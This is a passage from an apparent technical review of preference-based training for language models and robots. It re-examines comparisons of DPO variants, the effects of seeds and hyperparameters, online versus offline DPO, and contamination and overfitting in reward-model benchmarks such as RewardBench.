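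| Walker-walk | Nearly equal scores | 498 | 280 | 182 | 195 |
| Cheetah-run | Random pairs | 473 | 466 | 456 | 201 |
| Cheetah-run | Different torques | 440 | 307 | 370 | 206 |
| Cheetah-run | Nearly equal scores | 182 | 322 | 413 | 213 |

How the methods rank depends on which labels are wrong, even when the number of wrong labels is the same. On Walker-walk, PEBBLE has the highest average when errors are random, but RIME leads it by 5.3 standard errors when errors depend on torque. On Cheetah-run, RIME, PEBBLE and RUNE score about the same when errors are random, but RUNE leads RIME by 4.3 standard errors when errors fall on pairs with nearly equal scores. These are among the larger gaps in a big set of results, so their exact size is unreliable. SURF often did worst, probably because it labels extra pairs with its own reward model, which multiplies any errors.

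No people took part in these tests, and the simulated errors are informed guesses about the mistakes people make. When the errors depend on the reward model's scores, each method gets different wrong labels because it has its own reward model. The results show that the ranking of methods can change with the pattern of errors, but they don't establish which pattern real labellers produce.

Some errors do little harm. In the same study, a small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of the pairs of images it was shown of a pole balancing on a cart, mostly pairs that looked almost the same. An agent trained on its labels had a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with the same share of random errors. This may also be why people's labels worked well on the run task despite matching the oracle's only 58% of the time.

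There is direct evidence of systematic human error in feedback for language models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human judgements and found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

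### Rankings of methods under human labels

A few offline studies have compared several methods using both simulated and human labels. One of them, *Preference Transformer* (2023), introduces a method that scores each moment of a clip in light of what came before. On some easy locomotion tasks, the paper reports better results for its baselines with simulated labels than with human ones. It also reports that simulated and human labellers often disagree. In one example, a simulated ant moves through a maze, and the person considers which way it is heading while the program does not. The paper warns that tests with simulated labellers can be misleading.

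*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) compares its method, DPPO, with Preference Transformer combined with two offline algorithms, IQL and CQL. DPPO had the best average with both human and simulated labels. DPPO and the IQL version each performed about the same with either kind of label, but the CQL version did much worse with simulated labels. Replacing people with a perfect labeller therefore doesn't always make a method look better.

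To make such comparisons easier, *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) provides crowd-sourced labels for 30 tasks. It reports that agents trained on these labels perform about as well as agents trained on hand-written rewards. But the tasks include D4RL's Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah data, where agents trained on wrong rewards often perform well too, so similar performance there is weak evidence that the labels were good.

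Simulated labels remain common even though human labels are now available. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only an oracle in its main experiments and uses the human labels from Uni-RLHF only in an appendix. It suggests that labels from a crowd may mix different preferences, which may be hard for its algorithms to capture, and presents its method as one for a single annotator.

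These comparisons are all offline, so they can't show how online methods such as PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and REED would rank if people answered their queries. Testing this would be expensive but feasible. If one person labelled each pair, 280,000 answers, the number Metcalf and colleagues collected, would be enough to run seven methods on four tasks ten times each, with 1,000 labels per run.

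## Controlled re-comparisons of preference training for language models

Developers of language models often train on a fixed set of preference pairs, so they can compare DPO with another method using the same labels. Most alternatives to DPO change only the loss function, which should make any gain easy to explain. Researchers have proposed dozens of these variants, usually testing each with a different combination of model, data and benchmark. Several groups have since trained many of them under matched conditions.

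### How four successors change the loss

DPO compares how far training has moved the model towards each answer. This is $\rho_w = \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}$ for the preferred answer and $\rho_l$, defined the same way, for the rejected one. Let $a$ be an answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), and let $o = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of an answer with probability $p$.

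| Method | Loss | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l))$ | Learn from pairs without a separate reward model |
| IPO | $\left(\rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Avoid overfitting when the labels are all clear-cut |
| SimPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta(a_w - a_l) - \gamma)$ | Do without the reference model and correct for length |
| ORPO | $-\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | Combine two stages of training in one |
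| KTO | Separate terms for good and bad answers | Learn from single ratings instead of pairs |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap $\rho_w - \rho_l$ grows, so training on a preference pair always favors widening the gap, however large it already is. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for the overfitting this can cause. With $\beta$ at 0.1, IPO's loss is zero at a gap of 5 and rises beyond it.

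SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory, and uses the average log-probability per token because the total depends on length. If training makes every token 1% more likely, the total rises by about 2.0 for a 200-token answer but only 0.2 for a 20-token answer. SimPO also requires a minimum margin, $\gamma$.

Before preference training, models normally go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they learn to imitate example answers. ORPO does both at once. Its first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and its second trains it to favour that answer over the rejected one. KTO uses single answers marked good or bad, raising the log-ratio of good ones above a baseline and lowering that of bad ones. *InSPO* (2025) traces KTO's formula to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses.

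### Twenty methods and one hundred runs

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is a large controlled test of these losses that compares DPO with 19 variants, all trained in one program. Every method started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) Qwen 2.5 model and had five runs. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and the score was accuracy on 1,319 unseen GSM8K problems. The table shows DPO and six of the variants.

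| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

After a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026, no variant was significantly better than DPO and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changes to the loss make a difference of about one point and that the apparent gains are noise.

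The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Li states that it had 80% power to detect a gap of 0.8 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, five runs per method give about 20% power to detect that gap at the 5% level and about 2% at the corrected level. At the corrected level, 80% power would require a true gap of over three standard deviations, or more than seven points given DPO's spread. Detecting a one-point gain would need about 150 runs per method.

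The choice of correction also affects the results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings instead of the chance of making even one. With that limit set at 10%, ORPO and DPOP count as better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO count as worse.

Even if ORPO's lead is real, it may not come from better use of preferences. In a separate comparison at the same model size, plain SFT scored 54.4%, slightly above ORPO and well above DPO. ORPO's loss includes a similar imitation term, which could explain most of its lead. The two aren't fully comparable, because SFT used the dataset's reference solutions while the preference methods used answers the model had written.

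The ranking of the methods also changes with the set-up. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, trained the larger Falcon2-11B on GSM8K, making rejected answers by corrupting digits or by prompting a weaker model. They found that DPO outperformed KTO and ORPO.

### A fault that made different seeds identical

After the main experiments, Li discovered that the program had not passed the seed to the part that orders the training data. Every run of a method therefore saw the same examples in the same order and, starting from the same weights, usually ended with exactly the same model. The fault affected SFT and the offline preference methods, but Li repeated only some of the experiments:

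- At 0.5B there were no repeats. Most methods had identical scores for all three seeds, so each average amounts to a single run.
- At 1.5B, Li retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO with three working seeds each.
- At 3B, DPO has two corrected runs, and SFT, KTO and SimPO have one each.
- At 7B there were no repeats, so the ranking with SimPO first rests on one distinct run per method.

It is unclear how to interpret the 20-method sweep. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 methods had identical final losses across all five seeds. The models always chose the most likely next token, so identical training should give identical scores. But the results table lists a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points for every method. The scores may come from later runs than the losses.

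The corrected runs at 1.5B provide a partial check.

| Method | Original run | Average in the sweep | Average of three corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.2% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | 38.7% |

The sweep averages are within 0.7 points of the corrected averages, so they are probably about right for these four methods. The p-values are less trustworthy because they depend on standard deviations that the appendix seems to contradict. No corrected runs exist for ORPO or DPOP, the two variants with the best scores.

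IPO looks better in the corrected runs than in the sweep. It scored 52.5%, 52.2% and 52.0%, while DPO scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. The average gap is 3.2 points, with a p-value of about 0.01 by Welch's t-test. Three runs per method on one task can't establish a general advantage, but they are evidence against the view that the loss function hardly matters.

### Why SimPO came last and then first

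SimPO had the lowest accuracy of the main offline methods at 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, but the highest at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to model size.

SimPO's settings probably explain much of its poor result at 1.5B. Li writes that each variant used its published defaults, but the paper lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. That $\beta$ is normal for DPO, which sums log-probabilities over the whole answer, but very low for SimPO, which averages them per token. To meet the margin, the preferred answer's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta = 5$, which makes its average token $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a more usual choice, the required ratio is 1.6.

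With the low $\beta$, SimPO also keeps training on pairs it has already learned. Each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta(a_w - a_l))$. As the gap $a_w - a_l$ grows from 0 to 1, the sigmoid falls from 0.73 to 0.27 with the usual settings, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with the paper's settings.

Other researchers got much better results from SimPO with suitable settings. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested $\beta$ between 2 and 10 on an 8B model. SimPO raised the average benchmark score by 5.2 points over the SFT model, about one point less than DPO did on the same data.

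SimPO's first place at 7B depends on how the test program extracts answers. Strict matching accepts only the required format, while flexible extraction also accepts numbers written in other ways.

| Method at 7B | Strict matching | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

With flexible extraction, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. Even with strict matching, SimPO leads DPO by only about 1.4 standard errors, and that standard error reflects only the limited number of test problems (1,319). Variation between training runs would add to the uncertainty.

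Format distorts the 3B results even more. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible extraction. DPO seemed to improve the strict score, to 16.5% in the original run, but the flexible score fell to 42.9%. Li also tested the 1.5B models on harder maths problems and on three general reasoning benchmarks, where the methods differed by only about half a point. The experiments show that the methods differ on the task used for training, but not that any of them is better for language models in general.

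### Eight methods after tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four other methods on Llama and Mistral models. They tuned each method separately, trying at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates on their main tasks.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also removed two differences that had made earlier comparisons unfair. ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, normally combine SFT with preference training and have no $\beta$. They gave both methods a separate SFT stage first, then trained on the preference term alone with a $\beta$ added. In an 8B experiment on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to test how well models follow general instructions, the separate stage raised ORPO's win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. On a Reddit summarisation task,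 tuning the new $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points and ORPO's by 7.

After these changes, several earlier differences disappeared. On the Reddit task, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87%. Methods that score answers by comparison with a reference model, as DPO does, did not consistently do better or worse than methods that score them by their odds, as ORPO does.

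The one remaining difference was between pairwise and pointwise losses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four methods use pointwise losses, which push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. With the 8B model, the pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the pointwise methods. The pairwise methods also all scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B but was not consistent with a 3B model.

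Gorbatovski and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for the 8B result. This is the lowest value the test can give (1/70), because there are 70 ways to assign eight methods to two groups of four. The error bars beside the scores reflect uncertainty in the evaluation, not variation between training runs. To check that the result did not depend on one lucky configuration, they also averaged each method's three best settings, and all the pairwise methods still beat all the pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2.

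Their proposed explanation is that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity. Raising both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't change which is preferred, yet it changes a pointwise loss while leaving a pairwise loss the same. On easy tasks the model has spare capacity, and on very hard ones it learns little with either loss, so the gap should appear mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. This fits the results, but "medium" is hard to define before running the experiment.

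DPO performed about as well as the other pairwise methods. At 8B, SimPO and ORPO scored about two points higher than DPO on ArenaHard, but the confidence intervals overlapped. SimPO's competitive results here also suggest that it came last in the 20-method sweep because of the settings used there.

### How hard good settings are to find

Two methods can perform equally well at their best settings and still differ in how much tuning they need to get there. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, which is DPO with each log-ratio divided by the answer's length. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues criticise the common practice of comparing a tuned new method with a baseline at fixed default settings.

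Researchers trained Phi-3 Medium with DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO on data about safety and helpfulness, and a separate reward model judged the answers. At their best settings, the three methods had similar average scores, and DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time. When each method used its 75th-percentile setting instead, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model, while SimPO and LN-DPO did better than DPO on average over all the settings tried.

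These results depend on which settings the team included. DPO's $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged only from 1.0 to 2.5, close to values already known to work. A wider range contains more bad settings. SimPO also had 24 combinations of method-specific settings, compared with DPO's five, which gave it more chances to get a high best score by luck.

Hyperparameter tuning can matter more than the choice of loss. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied only DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ on five Qwen3 models. For the 4B model, the best setting scored 295 Elo points above the worst, equivalent to winning 84.5% of comparisons against it. DPO's total improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

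Good settings often failed on other data. The team repeated nine combinations on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and calculated the regret from reusing the first dataset's best setting:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{score of the reused setting}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

| Model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

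For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine combinations on the first dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback. If the two rankings were unrelated, each model would have a one-in-nine chance of such a reversal. Each configuration had only one training run, and a single pair of datasets isn't enough to show how common such reversals are. But a similar one occurred during the development of Tülu 3, a family of open language models. For the 70B model, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ scored 1.6 points higher than $2 \times 10^{-7}$ with one mixture of preference data and 3.2 points lower with another.

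Validation loss, measured on preference pairs held back from training, was little help in choosing settings. The combination of settings with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.53 over all benchmarks. Short trial runs worked better. The ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on the model.

A new loss with settings tuned for one dataset can therefore beat DPO with borrowed settings even if the loss itself is no better. Using one shared setting for every method, as much of Li's study does, is no fairer, because the same value of $\beta$ has different effects in different losses.

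### How much identical training runs differ

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. The earlier figure of 99 runs per method to detect a 2-point gain is based on this measurement. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point gain takes 44 runs and detecting a 5-point gain takes 16.

That deviation comes from small reinforcement learning experiments in which a program checked the answers, not from preference training. Other studies of post-training, the stage that includes both, mostly report much smaller values:

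- *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives 0.3 to 0.5 points for DPO and its own variant, over three seeds.
- *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) gives 0.4 to 0.6 points for two reinforcement learning methods, averaged over six maths benchmarks.
- *QLPO* (2026) gives 0.4 to 0.7 points over five benchmarks.
- In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs from one partly trained model scored 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2% on a trivia test, a standard deviation of 1.0 point.
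- In Li's corrected runs at 1.5B, the deviation was 0.7 points for DPO and 2.2 for KTO and SimPO. The printed values are lower because they divide by the number of runs instead of one less.

By the same formula, detecting a one-point gain takes about 4 runs per method when the standard deviation is 0.5, 16 when it is 1.0 and 76 when it is 2.2. But most estimates of the standard deviation come from only three runs, and a measured value of 0.5 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 3. Several studies found similar values, which is reassuring, but they measured averages over several benchmarks, which vary less than scores on a single benchmark.

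Low variation between ordinary runs also doesn't rule out an occasional collapse, like those in the online DPO experiments of Oh and colleagues. How much results vary depends on what is measured, too. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), the measured effect of a model's reasoning on its decisions changed sign between seeds. By contrast, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

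Testing more seeds than usual can be inexpensive for small models. Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours. At that rate, comparing two methods with 76 runs each would take about 46 GPU-hours and cost about $140 at the paper's price of $3 per hour, excluding evaluation. A 7B run took about six hours, so the same comparison at that size would cost about $2,700.

Some gains are clear even with few runs. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO raised a model's score for describing the content of its internal activations by 0.089 compared with SFT, and the standard deviation of that gain over five seeds was 0.010. The variant in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* beat ordinary DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points, about ten times the variation between seeds. The variant uses graded scores where DPO uses binary preferences, so it may do better because it gets more information rather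 than because it makes better use of the same labels.

### Length normalisation

The Tülu 3 developers compared DPO, SimPO, PPO and length-normalised DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from an SFT model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. Only length-normalised DPO improved on that score, reaching 57.3, and the developers used it for their final 8B and 70B models. Plain DPO scored 55.2, the better of two PPO runs scored 55.5, and the better of two SimPO runs scored 52.9.

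Length-normalised DPO's 2.1-point margin over plain DPO is large compared with most measured seed variation, but the two methods were not tuned equally. The developers list six settings for length-normalised DPO, with scores from 46.8 to 57.3, and one for plain DPO. The winning run also made only one pass through the data, while the plain DPO run made three. With three passes and otherwise the same settings, length-normalised DPO scored 53.4, less than plain DPO. Some of the gain may therefore come from shorter training.

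Ahrabian and colleagues found that LN-DPO, at its best settings, scored only 0.3% higher than DPO on average, but its answers were 16% shorter and the model stayed closer to its SFT starting point. SimPO, which also averages per token, shortened answers by 23%. The evidence for shorter answers of similar quality is therefore better than the evidence for a large improvement in quality.

### Learning from the model's latest answers

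Whether the training answers come from the starting model or a more recent copy makes a larger difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often it updated the copy of the model that wrote the training answers. Offline DPO used answers from the starting model throughout, semi-online DPO updated the copy at intervals, and online DPO updated it at every step. The paper also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to each prompt.

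A program checked the maths answers. A reward model scored the answers to general instructions, and DPO used the best and worst answer to each of those prompts for training. The table gives accuracy on the Math500 benchmark and win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two AI judges.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
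| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 55.0% |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on maths and by 22 to 30 points on AlpacaEval 2. The paper says its maths error bars cover 50 random seeds, but these are 50 sampled answers per problem, not 50 training runs. The result is still convincing because every version that used recent answers beat the offline version, on both kinds of task and with both judges. The gap of at least 22 points on AlpacaEval 2 is also far larger than any variation between ordinary runs in the studies above.

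The choice between online DPO and GRPO mattered less. The two scored almost the same on maths, online DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, and GRPO scored higher on ArenaHard when GPT-4o was the judge.

The advantage of recent answers has some theoretical support. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a simple case in which online DPO reaches a better policy than offline DPO. The Tülu 3 developers also found that including answers from the model they were about to train improved DPO's results. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents did worse when all the labels came from the start of training.

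Online training needs a labeller throughout, which is easy with a reward model but slow with people. Updating the model less often could make human labelling more practical. On maths, semi-online DPO did as well with an update every 100 steps as with one at every step, scoring 58.9%. For general instructions, where human preferences matter more, Lanchantin and colleagues tested intervals of only 5 and 10 steps.

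## Overfitting to reward-model benchmarks

Training a language model with every candidate reward model would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually compare reward models by their preference accuracy on a fixed set of test pairs. A reward model overfits to this benchmark if its score there improves more than its accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

One cause of overfitting is contamination, where the training data include test prompts or answers. Even without contamination, when developers try many versions and keep the one with the best test score, that score is partly due to luck. And if the better answers in a test tend to be longer or share a format, a reward model can score well by rewarding length or format instead of quality.

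### How RewardBench scores a reward model

The most widely used of these benchmarks is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets a point if the better one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. The prompts form four sections: Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431), which covers maths and code. The overall scores below are plain averages of the four section scores. The original formula also included older preference datasets at half weight.

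In October 2024 the top model was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). It scored 93.8, and the next model scored 92.7. With this number of prompts, a score near 94 has a standard error of about half a point, so the 1.1-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would be a more sensitive test.

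The software adds further error. RewardBench's maintainers describe the problem in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*. A user had run their program on another preference dataset, and one reward model's accuracy changed from 42.9% to 47.6% to 48.0% when the program processed one, two or three items at a time. This setting should make no difference. The maintainers found several causes:

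- For one type of model, a widely used software library handled groups of texts wrongly and gave five copies of the same text different scores.
- The program sometimes cut off the marker at the end of an answer, which is where the model produces its score.
- Some users formatted the conversations differently from the model's training data.
- Many public reward models had the wrong number of outputs.

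Rounding errors also affect nearly all modern models, and they can change which of two answers ranks higher when the scores are close. Even after the maintainers changed how the program prepares text, a stronger model's accuracy varied from 76.4% to 77.6%. The maintainers consider an error of 1–3% unavoidable on most results, which is as large as many gaps at the top of the leaderboard.

### Test prompts in the training data

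Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from public sources. RewardBench's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark. The table shows the number of prompts that share a run of more than seven words with the benchmark.

| Preference dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Share of RewardBench | Matching training prompts |
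|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 27% | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 13% | 2,394 |
| Skywork, version 0.1 | 673 | 23% | 5,402 |
| Skywork, version 0.2 | 460 | 15% | 445 |

Most of the matches in version 0.1 came from prompts that Llama 3.1 405B generated. The maintainers suspect that this model had trained on the test prompts. RewardBench was also vulnerable to contamination from the start, because it took many prompts from existing evaluations, some of which drew on popular training data.

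For version 0.2, Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the main source and retrained both models. The 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the remaining matches changed almost nothing. Both gains are about one standard error, too small to show that cleaning the data helped, but they are evidence against a large benefit from the overlap. A likely reason is that the training pairs shared prompts with the test but had newly generated answers, so memorising them would not help a model identify the better test answer.

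Score inflation from repeatedly picking the best-scoring version is harder to rule out. Liu and colleagues compared eight loss functions on RewardBench itself, and six scored within one point of each other. They later filtered their data further and reached 96.8, but held back the new models for more testing and wrote that the high scores might reflect overfitting. If ten versions were equally good and their test errors were independent, the best would score about 0.8 points above their true level. Versions tested on the same prompts make many of the same errors, so the real effect is probably smaller.

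Wrong labels can also reveal overfitting, because a good reward model should usually disagree with them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical method from educational testing to flag suspicious items in several benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One leading reward model agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, while its peers agreed 38% of the time. Land considers this consistent with contamination or with excessive tuning to the benchmark. This agreement is stronger evidence of overfitting than overlapping prompts are, because being better at judging answers would not obviously lead a model to repeat a benchmark's mistakes.

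The number of labels judged wrong depends on which AI models check them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels to be wrong. At least two of three AI models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38.

Cleaning the preference data may not be enough, because a reward model usually starts from a pre-trained language model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some wrote out complete test questions and answers that their input did not contain. The paper proposes recalculating each score with every leaked item marked wrong. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 15 of those 90 had leaked, its adjusted score is 75. This is a cautious estimate, because the model might have answered some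 of the 15 correctly without the leak.

### New prompts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench.

Much of that drop comes from the new test being harder rather than from overfitting. A model must now score the correct answer above three wrong ones. If it ranks each pair correctly 94.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it will succeed on only $0.943^3 = 84\%$ of prompts. The new test also covers harder skills, such as following exact instructions.

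The retrained 27B Skywork model's overall score fell from 94.3 on the old benchmark to 75.3 on the new one. Its score rose from 93.0 to 96.9 on safety and from 89.9 to 91.7 on the section that replaces Chat Hard. The drop came from maths, where it scored 67.2, compared with 98.1 on the old Reasoning section, and from exact instructions, where it scored 37.5. The old benchmark did not test exact instructions separately.

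### Rewritten prompts and answers

A flaw in the old maths questions may explain part of this difference. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so the model had evidently relied partly on the format.

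Wu and colleagues made 28 kinds of changes to RewardBench items, none of which should affect which answer is better. They tested ten leading reward models, and models of all types and sizes performed worse. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Some of the changes were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of faulty code. Paraphrasing is a fairer test of ordinary use, and it usually lowered accuracy less. The table shows the accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained.

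| Section | Original items | All changes, average | Drop from all changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |

Accuracy fell sharply even for a model trained on a general set of conversations rather than to top the leaderboard. Large drops after rewriting therefore show that a reward model is brittle, but not that it overfitted to RewardBench.

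### Rankings hold up better than scores

A benchmark with inflated scores can still rank reward models correctly. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on both versions of RewardBench. Scores were far lower on the new version, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.97. Three of the models were deliberately trained on reversed labels, so any test would rank them last. Without those three, the correlation calculated from the published scores is still about 0.90, so the two versions rank the models similarly.

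The agreement was weaker for reward models from other developers. Malik and colleagues see this as a possible sign that those developers had optimised for the old benchmark, which their own team had not done.

Rankings also agree less well with human preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark that includes votes by real users. Across the same 17 models, RewardBench's correlation with the human part of PPE is 0.94, but it falls to about 0.26 without the three bad models. The other 14 models all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on that part, so chance could easily reorder them. These results support using RewardBench to compare how well reward models recognise correct answers, but not how well they predict what people prefer.

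### Whether a higher score means better training

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per prompt, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and best-of-N performance was 0.87.

They also trained a Tülu 3 model with PPO using each of the 17 reward models. The table shows five of them. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table's last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

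| Starting model for the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the language model. Nine reward models shared their origin with the language model and had trained on similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but all nine led to PPO scores between 59.5 and 60.7, with no clear relation between the two. The benchmark was useful for identifying bad reward models but not for ranking the decent ones. Each PPO score comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, which may have hidden small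 differences.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the performance of language models trained with them. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. It did worse than an ordinary reward model on all four sections of RewardBench, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, but it led to better answers when they used it to select or train on outputs, winning up to 59% of comparisons. An AI judge decided these comparisons, so the advantage might differ with human judges.

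### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. In a simple model where each answer $y$ has its own adjustable weight, training changes that weight at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

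where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model gives the answer and $\bar r$ is the average reward of its answers. (This leaves out the penalty for drifting from the reference model.) If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, almost nothing changes.

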